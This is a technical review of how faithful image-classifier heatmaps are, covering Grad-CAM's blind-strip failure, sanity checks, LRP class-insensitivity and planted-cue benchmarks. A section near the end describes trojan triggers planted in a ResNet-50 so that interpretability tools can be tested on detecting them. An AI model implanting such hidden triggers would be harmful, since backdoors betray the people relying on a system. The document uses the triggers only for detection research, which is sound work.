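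It is uncertain how much suppressor variables distort heatmaps in practice. Most of the evidence comes from one research group in Berlin, working with data it designed to contain the problem. Wilming and colleagues say that the effect is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields, and they recommend simulations with realistic data from the field in question. *EXACT*, a platform that automatically scores submitted attribution methods, partly does this with brain scans of 1,007 healthy adults. Its designers paste three to five artificial lesions, either round or irregular, onto each image at exactly known positions, and the networks have to tell the two kinds apart. Clark and colleagues report that the maps for these scans were better when the networks had undergone deeper pre-training, or pre-training on the same collection of scans.

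## Heatmaps that mark pixels the network cannot see

Grad-CAM sometimes marks pixels as important even though they cannot affect the network's output. A faithful heatmap may include suppressor variables, because they do affect the output, but the same reasoning cannot justify marking these pixels.

### A network with a blind strip

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, demonstrated this with a modified VGG16, a standard image network whose convolutional layers feed into three dense layers. They removed the last pooling step, so the final feature maps have 14 by 14 cells. They then fixed every weight between the bottom nine rows of cells and the first dense layer at zero throughout training, so nothing in those rows can affect the output.

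Only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, have no effect on the output, although the nine rows of cells make up 64% of the last layer. Each cell in that layer depends on a square of up to 196 by 196 pixels, known as its receptive field. The fifth row of cells, just above those nine, is centred about 72 pixels from the top of the image, so it still responds to pixels 98 rows further down, at row 170.

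The modified network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the block. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the drop in accuracy was small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the centre.

They then made two test sets, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes. Each image in the first set joins the top 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class. For the second set, they used an image generator to draw one animal stacked on another of the same kind, then cropped the pictures so that the lower animal lay mostly in the blind strip.

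Their score compares the heat in the blind strip with the heat in the whole map $\Lambda$:

$$\mu(\Lambda) = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{strip}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. A map that is faithful to this network scores 0. A map with the same heat everywhere would score $\sqrt{54/224}$, about 0.49. The table gives the averages multiplied by 100, for Grad-CAM and seven relatives that mostly differ in how they weight the feature maps.

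| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Because the score uses squares, a map that scores 22.7 has about 5% of its squared heat in the strip, so the scores are not percentages of the heat. Scores also vary a lot between maps, with a standard deviation of 13.4 for Grad-CAM on the joined photographs, so some maps have almost no heat in the strip and others have much more than average. Eigen-CAM puts more heat in the strip than a uniform map would.

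A localisation test could miss this failure because the lower animal belongs to the predicted class, so heat on it would count as correct. In a medical image with two lesions, a similar map could lead a radiologist to believe that the network had used both.

### One weight for a whole feature map

Grad-CAM multiplies every cell of a feature map by the same weight, which is the gradient averaged over all the map's cells. Suppose a network has one feature map with two cells, one for the top of the image and one for the bottom. The top cell holds 1, the bottom cell holds 3, and the network's score is twice the top cell's value. The gradients are then 2 and 0, so the weight is 1. The bottom cell therefore gets three times as much heat as the top one, although it has no effect on the score.

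In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020), Draelos and Carin had already identified the averaging step as the cause. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient. In the two-cell example, it gives the top cell 2 × 1 = 2 and the bottom cell 0 × 3 = 0.

That explains HiResCAM's perfect scores in the table, but HiResCAM makes the opposite mistake of leaving out pixels that can affect the output. Its maps for the modified VGG16 are blank in the bottom 136 rows of pixels, 61% of the image, although only the bottom 54 rows have no effect. The other 82 rows can change the output because they lie within the receptive fields of cells further up. HiResCAM correctly identifies which cells the network uses, but the heatmap shows those cells at their own positions in the image, not over all the pixels that feed into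 them.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simpler network, with one convolutional layer of $V$ filters, one pooling step and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the image are zero, and all other weights are random draws from a normal distribution. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM heat at any cell is at least

$$C\,\lVert m \rVert_2$$

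where $m$ is the patch of image under the cell and $C$ is a positive number that doesn't depend on where the cell is. Every patch that isn't completely black therefore gets some heat on average, even in the half that the network ignores.

The theorem shows only that the heatmap value at a cell is positive on average across random, untrained networks. In these networks, the weights of the feature maps are as likely to be negative as positive, so the weighted sum at a cell averages zero. Grad-CAM then replaces negative sums with 0, which makes the average positive. In any one random network, a given cell still has about an even chance of being blank. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply after training, so the evidence about trained networks comes from the experiment.

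The experiment's result also depends on the type of network. Averaging the gradient does harm only when the layers above treat locations differently, as VGG16's dense layers do. Many later networks, such as ResNet-50, average each final feature map into one number and pass these numbers to a single linear layer. The gradient is then the same in every cell of a map, so averaging changes nothing, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical heatmaps from those maps. Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave extending their theory to ResNet-like networks to future work, and their 2025 IJCAI extended abstract repeats the original results without adding this extension.

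Most other attribution methods would leave the blind strip dark. Its pixels have a gradient of 0, so the input gradient and Integrated Gradients both score them 0. Occlusion also scores them 0, because covering them doesn't change the output.

### How finely a heatmap can point

Even where averaging is harmless, the grid of cells can be coarser than VGG16's 14 by 14. ResNet-50's last feature maps have 7 by 7 cells, so on an image of 224 by 224 pixels each cell stands for a block of 32 by 32 pixels, four times the area of a VGG16 block. On a chest film 35 cm wide, that block is 5 cm across. The heatmap's rounded outlines come from interpolation between 49 numbers and don't trace anything in the patient.

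The receptive fields extend much further than these blocks. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, point out that even a few 3 by 3 convolutions on a 7 by 7 grid cover most of it. A cell depends on a square 3 cells wide after one such convolution, 5 cells wide after two, and 7 cells wide after three, so after three the central cell depends on the whole image. Heat in a cell shows that the network detected a useful feature there, but some of the pixels that produced the feature may be several cells away.

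### Randomising the network's weights

Grad-CAM had done comparatively well in earlier checks of faithfulness. Selvaraju and colleagues compared its maps with occlusion maps for 2,510 photographs and found a rank correlation of 0.254, compared with 0.168 for Guided Backprop, a popular alternative. Both correlations are low. Grad-CAM also passed what became the best-known test of attribution methods.

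Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of a trained network's final layer with random numbers, then randomised each layer below in turn until the whole network was random, comparing the heatmap at each step with the original. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact. They ran the tests on Inception v3, a large ImageNet network, and on small networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothes.

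The input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but the Guided Backprop maps hardly changed, even when every layer was random. Guided Backprop works like the input gradient, except that it sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back through the network. This produces clean, sharp maps that look much like an edge detector's output. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps together, hardly changed either.

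After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients maps, and the rank correlation between absolute scores stayed high. When the scores kept their signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both results make sense for a method that multiplies a gradient by the pixel's value. For example, if four pixels have values 0, 0, 1 and 9, gradients of 3, −2, −1 and 2 give scores of 0, 0, −1 and 18, while the unrelated gradients −1, 4, 2 and −3 give 0, 0, 2 and −27. Both maps rank the pixels in the same order if we ignore the signs, because the image determines most of the pattern.

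Later work supports reading the signed scores. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues found that randomising the last layer alone brought the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients close to zero. Randomisation changed the scores of every method they tested that leaves the gradient unmodified.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks had learned nothing that links digits to their true labels. Guided Backprop's maps changed, but they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and someone who saw only the map could easily find it convincing.

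### Why some rules lose the class

Sixt and colleagues found that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code had kept Guided Backprop maps identical when early layers were randomised. With Sixt and colleagues' own code, the maps still stayed the same when they randomised the last layer, which distinguishes between classes. Several other methods failed in the same way, including Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternAttribution and the widely used versions of LRP that favour positive contributions.

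For some of these methods they could prove why. The $z^+$ rule is a form of LRP that counts only positive contributions. Each layer then amounts to multiplication by a matrix with no negative entries, and the whole backward pass is a product of such matrices. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of this kind converges to a matrix of rank one:

$$A_1 A_2 A_3 \cdots \;\to\; c\,\gamma^{\top}$$

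Multiplying this matrix by any vector $v$ gives $c\,(\gamma^{\top} v)$, which is the fixed vector $c$ times a number. Here $v$ is the relevance at the top of the network and $c$ is the heatmap. Software rescales heatmaps before displaying them, so choosing a different class can change little except the map's sign.

The convergence is visible even in a network with two neurons per layer, where each neuron passes three quarters of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and one quarter to the other neuron in that layer. To explain "cat", we start with relevance (1, 0), and to explain "dog", with (0, 1). One layer down, they are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). After ten layers, they are (0.5005, 0.4995) and (0.4995, 0.5005), too close to tell apart on a heatmap.

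Negative entries can prevent this convergence. Suppose instead that each layer passes the sum of the two values to the first neuron and their difference to the second. After two layers, (1, 0) becomes (2, 0) and (0, 1) becomes (0, 2), so the explanations remain just as different. The input gradient keeps its negative entries and doesn't converge. The basic LRP rule, which equals the gradient times the input in a ReLU network without constant terms, doesn't converge either.

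Sixt and colleagues measured convergence in real networks by feeding pairs of random relevance vectors into the backward pass and comparing the outputs. For VGG16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, nearly all the modified methods brought the two vectors to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The exceptions were the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other.

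They also used each method to explain the correct class and then a random one, leaving the trained network intact. They compared the two maps by structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the $z^+$ rule produced almost the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

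Many practitioners now combine rules, using the basic one for the dense layers and a positive-leaning one for the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues also tested this combination and found that VGG16's dense layers could strengthen or weaken whole areas of the map but could not change which details stood out within them. The combination didn't solve the problem in ResNet-50.

The theorem doesn't cover Guided Backprop, whose backward pass isn't a plain product of matrices. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a broader theory that covers this method and, according to the paper, needs milder assumptions.

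Sixt and colleagues concede that the loss may not matter in every application. Low-level features may be enough to show signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan, for example, because the scan contains no competing evidence for another class. They also suggest that the problem went unnoticed for so long because the usual test photographs contain only one object, so a map that ignores the class still marks the right object.

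### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, base their criticism on the same feature of these datasets. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to mark. A random network may respond to it as strongly as a trained one, in which case we can learn little about the attribution method from two similar maps.

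They therefore designed tasks in which the right map differs from the one expected of a random network. In one task, they placed two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes while ignoring the other. The network reached an accuracy of about 77%. The input gradient and Guided Backprop both marked only the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for a random one, so Guided Backprop passes by this standard.

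The result refutes the claim that Guided Backprop is independent of the model, but it does not contradict Sixt and colleagues' finding. Training on the new task can change every layer, so a method that responds only to the early layers could also pass. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye from a few examples, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. They don't dispute that an explanation must depend on the model.

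In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began with a contradiction between two kinds of test. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP do badly on tests that randomise the network. But when they blurred the patches that each map ranked highest, these methods were much better than the input gradient or Integrated Gradients at finding the patches that mattered to the network's score. At least four of the six authors also wrote the original LRP paper, so they have an interest in the outcome, but others can check their arguments.

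Methods score best on the randomisation test when their maps before and after randomisation are least similar, so a method that ignored the network and printed random dots would get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which may partly explain why they do well on the test.

Randomising a network from the top down also leaves much of its behaviour in place. If the early layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, the grass stays irrelevant however the later layers are randomised, so a faithful map has to leave it dark both before and after. Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. For two equally large groups of neurons, one five times as active as the other, Binder and colleagues' formula implies that when the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's exceeds it in only about 6% of random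 draws.

Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, the network's class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful heatmap should hardly change.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass. In the version published in 2023, they criticise the test more mildly than in the preprint, saying that it "can be overinterpreted" as a primary criterion.

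These arguments explain why a good map may change only partly, but they don't explain maps that stay the same when the class changes. Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the correct class and a random one in a trained network with its weights intact, so the objections about randomised networks don't apply. The case against using the converging rules to explain a choice between classes is therefore still strong. The rules' good results with blurred patches are compatible with this, because in a photograph of one object, a map of the object's outline will often include the pixels the network needs.

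Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, tried to fix the test with two modified versions. The first samples repeatedly to reduce the influence of noise. The second measures how much more complex a map becomes once the whole network is random, instead of comparing maps. Random dots would presumably fail the second version, because they are about as complex before randomisation as after. Hedström et al. report that both versions are more reliable than the original, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) presents the same two modifications.

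Researchers still use the original test. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applies three forms of it from a software toolkit, shuffling weights from the top down, from the bottom up, and in one layer at a time. Eleven of the twelve correlations it reports lie between −0.18 and 0.30, but the twelfth, from shuffling a single layer, is 0.92. Either the method is insensitive to that layer or the layer has little influence on the network's output, and the test cannot distinguish between the two.

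*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes low similarity between heatmaps before and after weight randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model uses. Grad-CAM is a counterexample. Its maps change when the weights are randomised, so it passes the test, but it still highlighted animals that the modified VGG16 could not see.

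## Photographs with evidence planted at a known place

A network with a blind strip only tests whether a heatmap is dark where it should be. To check the bright areas, researchers usually compare the map with an outline a person has drawn around the object. A faithful map scores badly against this outline if the network relied on something else in the photograph, as with the hospital's metal mark. For example, *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) describes a network that recognises baseball bats by finding a hitter and a glove.

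Researchers can know better where an attribution map should point if they plant the evidence themselves, as in the benchmark with Tetris shapes. In photographs, however, planting a reliable cue is not enough if the network can classify the image without it. In 2020, Adebayo and others combined dogs and birds with backgrounds that matched the class perfectly, and treated the background as the only correct region for a map to mark. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on that dataset. It was highly accurate with the animal alone, with the background alone and with both, so a map that marked the animal might have been faithful to the network.

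### Proving that a network used the cue

Zhou and colleagues make the original evidence unreliable before they add the cue. They keep each photograph's label with probability $r$ and switch it to the other class otherwise. Then they alter the photograph according to its new label, for instance by stamping a watermark on every photograph in the positive class.

Take photographs of two species of tern, with $r = 0.8$. A network that recognised the species perfectly but ignored the watermark would agree with the new labels 80% of the time, and nothing else in the original photographs could raise that figure. In general, the ceiling for a network that ignores the cue is

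$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

An expected accuracy above $p^*$ therefore proves that the network used the cue. At $r = 0.5$ the new labels are coin tosses, so a network with near-perfect accuracy must get almost all of it from the cue. A network that scores below $p^*$ may still have used the cue.

On a finite test set, a network could beat the ceiling by luck. The chance that it gets at least a fraction $p$ of $N$ photographs right without the cue is at most

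$$\sum_{k \ge pN} \binom{N}{k} (p^*)^k (1-p^*)^{N-k}$$

With 200 test photographs and a ceiling of 50%, an accuracy of 60% or more would happen by luck about 0.3% of the time. For 95% or more, the chance is less than one in $10^{40}$.

The answer key must also account for missing cues. Suppose positive pictures have a watermark at the top edge and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network can recognise a negative picture by its empty top edge, so an attribution method can be right to credit that edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every place where a cue could have appeared as correct, whatever the picture's class.

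### Five cues in photographs of birds

They collected 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species, which form four easily confused pairs. The five cues were a watermark, a blur, a change of brightness, a shift of hue and added pixel noise. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks at $r = 0.5$, each on a random pair of similar species with a random cue added only to the positive class. Seventy of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy.

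For these networks, nearly all the credit should fall in the altered region. Zhou and colleagues measured how much of it did for the input gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the picture), Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. No method consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% in regions that covered 40% of the picture, so a pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times as much credit as one outside.

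Part of that third may be faithful, because a network can recognise a brightened region more easily by comparing it with its surroundings, which makes the surrounding pixels suppressor variables. Zhou and colleagues assume that only the altered region carries information about the cue, which is reasonable for a watermark but doubtful for brightness and hue.

The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, so a map for a negative prediction could easily mislead. The networks had to rely more on the cue as their accuracy rose during training, but the credit given to the cue rose steadily only for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP also gave fainter watermarks less credit than conspicuous ones, even though the networks used both. This is a problem for anyone looking for artefacts, because people can find the conspicuous ones without help.

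Another test raised $r$ so that the birds became informative again. The Shapley value gives a minimum for the cue's share of the credit. Accuracy is 0.5 with neither cue nor bird, about 1 with the cue, and at most $r$ with the bird alone. The cue therefore adds 0.5 if it comes first and at least $1-r$ if it comes second. Its share is the average of these two gains divided by the total gain of 0.5, which is at least $1.5 - r$, or 70% at $r = 0.8$. The credit SHAP gave to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as it should. For the other cues, even SHAP did not follow the expected trend.

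The procedure also works for text. Zhou and colleagues changed every article in a set of beer reviews to "the" or "a" depending on each review's random label, and a network learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy. The articles received 8.6% of the network's attention weight, which some researchers read as attribution. This was little more than their 7.9% share of the words.

### Grids with disconnected cells

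In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele planted whole photographs as the evidence, arranging four in a 2 by 2 grid. They used each method to explain the network's score for the class of one cell, then measured the share of positive credit that fell in that cell. A map that spread its credit evenly would score 25%. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, and computed 2,000 attributions per method for two ImageNet networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18.

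A simple grid has the same weakness as an object outline, because the network processes all four cells together. In one grid with two breeds of dog, occluding the dog at bottom right changed the score for the breed at top left, so crediting the bottom-right dog for that score was faithful to the network even though it was the wrong breed.

Rao and colleagues remove the ambiguity by running each photograph through the network separately and giving each cell its own final classifier, so the other three cells cannot affect its score. They also put a second photograph of the top-left class in the bottom-right cell to test whether a method marks everything that resembles the class.

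Grad-CAM and most related methods credited both copies because they give each feature map one weight for the whole grid, which is also why they marked the blind strip. Layer-CAM, which doesn't average the gradient, did not make this mistake. The disconnected grid therefore exposes the error in ResNet-18 as well, although averaging is harmless in that network's ordinary form.

The input gradient, Integrated Gradients and the product of gradient and input were nearly perfect on the disconnected grid, as expected, since the gradient outside the cell is zero. But on the connected grid, the same methods assigned positive credit outside the correct cell almost as often as inside it. Passing the disconnected test shows that a method doesn't credit pixels that can't affect the output, but it is weak evidence that the method ranks the other pixels well.

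RISE, which covers the picture with random masks and averages the results, performed poorly in both kinds of grid when Rao and colleagues tested it with 1,000 masks per picture. Pixels outside the correct cell share masks with pixels inside it, so they also receive some of the credit.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM had looked much better than the gradient methods on connected grids, but the comparison was unfair. Grad-CAM normally explains only the short part of the network between the last convolutional layer and the output, whereas Integrated Gradients usually explains the whole network, from the input pixels to the output.

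Rao and colleagues therefore applied every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. Integrated Gradients and the product of gradient and input localised about as well as Grad-CAM at the last layer, and Grad-CAM localised very poorly at early layers. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent lead had come from being applied at the last layer.

Blurring an Integrated Gradients map also greatly improved its score. Neighbouring pixels often receive large positive and negative credits that look like noise, and a blur lets these cancel. On VGG11, a heavily blurred map computed at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Blurring also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' localisation scores from 0.34 to 0.80, so the methods then tended to succeed and fail on the same grids.

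The blur had a standard deviation of about 64 pixels, and each photograph in the grid was 224 pixels wide. A blur that wide suits a task where the target fills a quarter of the picture, but it would spread the credit for a tumour 20 pixels across far beyond the tumour's edges.

Blurring the product of gradient and input helped on VGG11 but not on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suspected the cause was batch normalisation, which centres the values inside a network around zero and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. When they added batch normalisation to VGG11, blurring no longer helped there either.

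### Evidence in more than one place

The bird and grid experiments each put the evidence in one region. Kim and colleagues varied how many regions a network has to combine. Their pictures are black, 64 by 64 pixels, with up to three white objects at random places: a letter (A or B), a large box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small box (4 by 4).

They trained convolutional networks on seven rules. Two are simple, such as "class 1 if the large box is present". The other five involve several objects, such as "class 1 if both boxes are present". To check that a network had learned its rule, they tested it separately on every combination of objects. Accuracy was at least 90% for each combination and usually close to 100%.

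A map counted as successful if more than half of its total credit fell on the relevant objects. Under the simple rules, most of the ten methods passed this threshold on average, but the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop and the similar DeConvNet did not. Only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded for every combination of objects under both simple rules. Maps also got worse when irrelevant objects were present, even though the rule had not changed.

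On the rules with several objects, every method did worse, and most averages fell below one half. Only the variant of LRP with a small $\varepsilon$ in the denominator succeeded for every combination under any of these rules, and it did so only under the two-box rule. Two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG16, gave similar results. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, no method's worst result came near one half, even on the simple rules.

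Under one of the rules, a picture with the large box is class 1 if it also has the small box and class 0 if it does not. If the large box is absent, the letter decides the class, and B means class 1. A picture with the large box, a B and no small box is therefore class 0. Removing the large box would change the class to 1, while removing the letter would not change it, so the large box should get the credit. Of the 15 method variants, 13 had their lowest score on pictures of this kind, and most gave the letter more credit than the large box.

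The answer key is less certain to be right when the letter is an A. The class is again 0, and the key again assigns all the credit to the large box, but the A would make the class 0 even without that box. A network that gives the right answer for every combination doesn't necessarily check for the large box first. It could equally have learned that an A without the small box means 0. The key also gives no credit to the absence of the small box, which is part of the evidence under either rule but has no fixed place in the picture.

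Kim and colleagues preferred shares of credit to the more common overlap score because overlap can hide errors. Suppose a map gives each pixel of the relevant object a credit of 1 and each pixel of an irrelevant object 0.8. If overlap is calculated from the pixels with the most credit, taking as many as the relevant object contains, it is a perfect 1 for the relevant object and 0 for the other. The shares of credit are 0.75 and 0.24, so about a quarter of the credit went to the wrong object.

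### Trojan triggers and the blank map

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, planted the evidence as a trojan, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, a few of which had a small picture inserted and a false label. One of these pictures, a smiley face, was meant to make the network answer "bullfrog" for any photograph. Each of the four trigger pictures fooled the network on at least 85% of the photographs that picture was meant for.

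The trigger is a square of 64 by 64 pixels in a photograph of 224 by 224. Casper and colleagues compared 16 methods on 100 photographs with triggers. They scaled each map to values between −1 and 1 and added up its pixel-by-pixel distance from a mask $m$ that is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere:

$$D = \sum_i |\phi_i - m_i|$$

Lower scores are better. Most methods usually scored better than an edge detector, but most almost always scored worse than a blank map, in which every pixel is 0. Only occlusion frequently scored better than the blank map.

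The result sounds devastating, but this distance does favour blank maps. A blank map is wrong only on the trigger, which covers 4,096 of the 50,176 pixels, or 8.2%. For a map without negative values, the distance is

$$D = 4096 - \sum_{\text{trigger}} \phi_i + \sum_{\text{elsewhere}} \phi_i$$

so the map beats the blank one only if more than half of its credit falls on the trigger. That is the same threshold as Kim and colleagues' definition of success. A map that puts 45% of its credit on the trigger gives a trigger pixel about nine times as much credit as any other pixel on average. An engineer would spot the smiley face at once, but the map still loses to a blank one. It could even improve its score by fading, because dividing all its values by two would halve its deficit.

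Negative values further disadvantage methods with noisy signs, such as the product of gradient and input. A map with equal amounts of positive and negative credit on the trigger, and none elsewhere, scores the same as a blank map.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a map can be informative without beating the blank one. They also call the blank map a weak baseline, because a method could beat it by highlighting a single pixel of the trigger. A single pixel is enough only if the rest of the map is completely dark.

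A later version, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, replaced the distance with the correlation between map and mask, which doesn't depend on the map's overall brightness. A blank map has no defined correlation, so the edge detector became the baseline. Occlusion was again the only method to beat the baseline consistently, this time on both a ResNet-50 and a VGG19. Five others beat it on average, by modest margins: the input gradient, LIME, Shapley sampling and two simple perturbation methods. The blank map's earlier win therefore depended heavily on the choice of score.

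This task suits occlusion because one compact patch decides the class, and covering it removes the trojan's effect. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion struggles with very small features, very large features and sets of features. The two redundant tumour patches in the toy slide are an example of such a set. All 16 methods also need photographs that already contain the trigger, and an engineer who has such photographs might find the problem just by looking at which ones the network gets wrong.

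### Gradients that leak into an empty block

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces BlockMNIST, a dataset of pictures that each consist of two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains the same pattern of lines in every picture and carries no information about the class. The order of the blocks is random, so the position of the planted evidence varies from picture to picture.

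A ResNet-18 and a simpler fully connected network both reached 99.99% accuracy. When Shah and colleagues blanked the null block, almost every prediction stayed the same, so the networks were using the digit to predict the class. Yet the input gradients marked the null block as well as the digit.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. They hypothesise that a gradient marks both where the evidence is in this picture and where it appears in other pictures. To test this, they made a second dataset in which the digit was always at the top. The gradients of networks trained on it marked the digit and left the null block largely dark, although both blocks looked the same as before.

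The effect occurs even when the input is two numbers. One number is the evidence, either 1 or −1, and the other is 0, in either order. The function $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ classifies every case correctly, but its gradient at (1, 0) is (1, 1), so the empty position gets as much credit as the informative one.

They proved a more general version for inputs made of $2m$ blocks. The evidence appears in one of the first $m$ blocks, chosen at random, and never in the last $m$. All blocks contain slight noise. For a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes whose gradient has the same size in each of the first $m$ blocks:

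$$\lVert \nabla_j \rVert = c > 0 \;\; (j \le m), \qquad \lVert \nabla_j \rVert = 0 \;\; (j > m)$$

The gradient therefore separates places that sometimes hold evidence from places that never do, but it doesn't show which place holds the evidence in a given input. The theorem proves only that such a classifier exists, and real networks are not infinitely wide. But a network with 10,000 hidden neurons, trained on inputs of this kind with ten numbers each, gave equal weight to all five possible positions, as predicted.

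The leaking gradient correctly measures sensitivity, because the score may well respond to a faint stroke in the null block that resembles part of a digit. Leakage is an error only if someone takes the gradient to show where the evidence is.

Multiplying the gradient by the input solves the two-number example, since (1, 1) times (1, 0) is (1, 0). It would not fully solve BlockMNIST, because the lines in the null block are not zero.

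Shah and colleagues solved the problem by training other networks adversarially, which means on pictures altered by small changes chosen to cause mistakes. These networks were just as accurate on BlockMNIST, and their gradients marked only the digit. Learning to resist small misleading changes should make a network less likely to respond to a faint stroke in the wrong block, though Shah and colleagues leave the exact mechanism to future work.

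They found a similar difference in ordinary photographs. They trained one new network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only those with the smallest, then compared their accuracy. For standard ResNets on two photograph datasets, the pixels with the smallest gradients gave higher accuracy whenever fewer than about 40% of pixels were kept. For adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients gave higher accuracy. This test assumes that a retrained network uses the same features as the original, so they also built a dataset with a known answer.

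Adversarial training is only a partial remedy. It lowered accuracy on the ordinary photographs. Kim and colleagues also found that it improved the input gradient and SmoothGrad on their simple rules, but every method still did worse when the evidence lay in several places.

### Vision transformers

All the image experiments above used convolutional or fully connected networks. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and combine information across the patches through a mechanism called attention. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, including several kinds of transformer. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not carry over reliably to transformers.

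Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ scored highest on convolutional networks and most of the transformers when the test was whether the map's brightest point fell inside a box around the object. Replacing the boxes with exact object masks showed that most of this lead came from saturation. A large box is easy to hit, so many maps score near the maximum and the score no longer measures precision. Attention rollout, which multiplies a transformer's attention values across layers, gave stable maps that localised poorly, and it could be computed for only one of the transformers.

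Nishankar and colleagues scored localisation against objects in ordinary photographs, so their scores can't show whether a transformer relied on the object or its background. Of the earlier benchmarks they list, only FunnyBirds has known answers and covers transformers, but it uses synthetic pictures and only the original type of transformer.

*HiLRP* (2026) compares 14 methods on 10 architectures and finds no existing method reliable on every family of vision transformers. The paper also proposes a new method, so this finding may not be impartial. It reports that a popular score, Faithfulness Correlation, was indistinguishable from noise in every case where it could be calculated. The score measures how closely the drop in the network's output when random sets of pixels are covered matches the credit those pixels received. Nishankar and colleagues also found that it barely distinguished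 between methods.

### Method, model or score

Planted evidence makes it possible to trace many of these errors to their source, which an object outline cannot do.

| Finding | Source of the error | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM credits a disconnected cell (Rao and colleagues) | Method | The cell cannot affect the score |
| Credit falls outside a watermark (Zhou and colleagues) | Mostly method | Accuracy proves that the network used the watermark |
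| The letter gets the credit when the large box decides (Kim and colleagues) | Method | Removing the letter would not change the class |
| Occlusion credits the wrong dog in a connected grid (Rao and colleagues) | Model | Covering that dog changes the score |
| Gradients mark the null block (Shah and colleagues) | Model, and the reading of gradients as locations | Adversarial training removes the effect |
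| Most maps lose to a blank map (Casper and colleagues) | Largely score | A map needs over half its credit on 8.2% of the picture |
| Overlap is perfect although a second object is highlighted (Kim and colleagues) | Score | The cut-off discards the second object |

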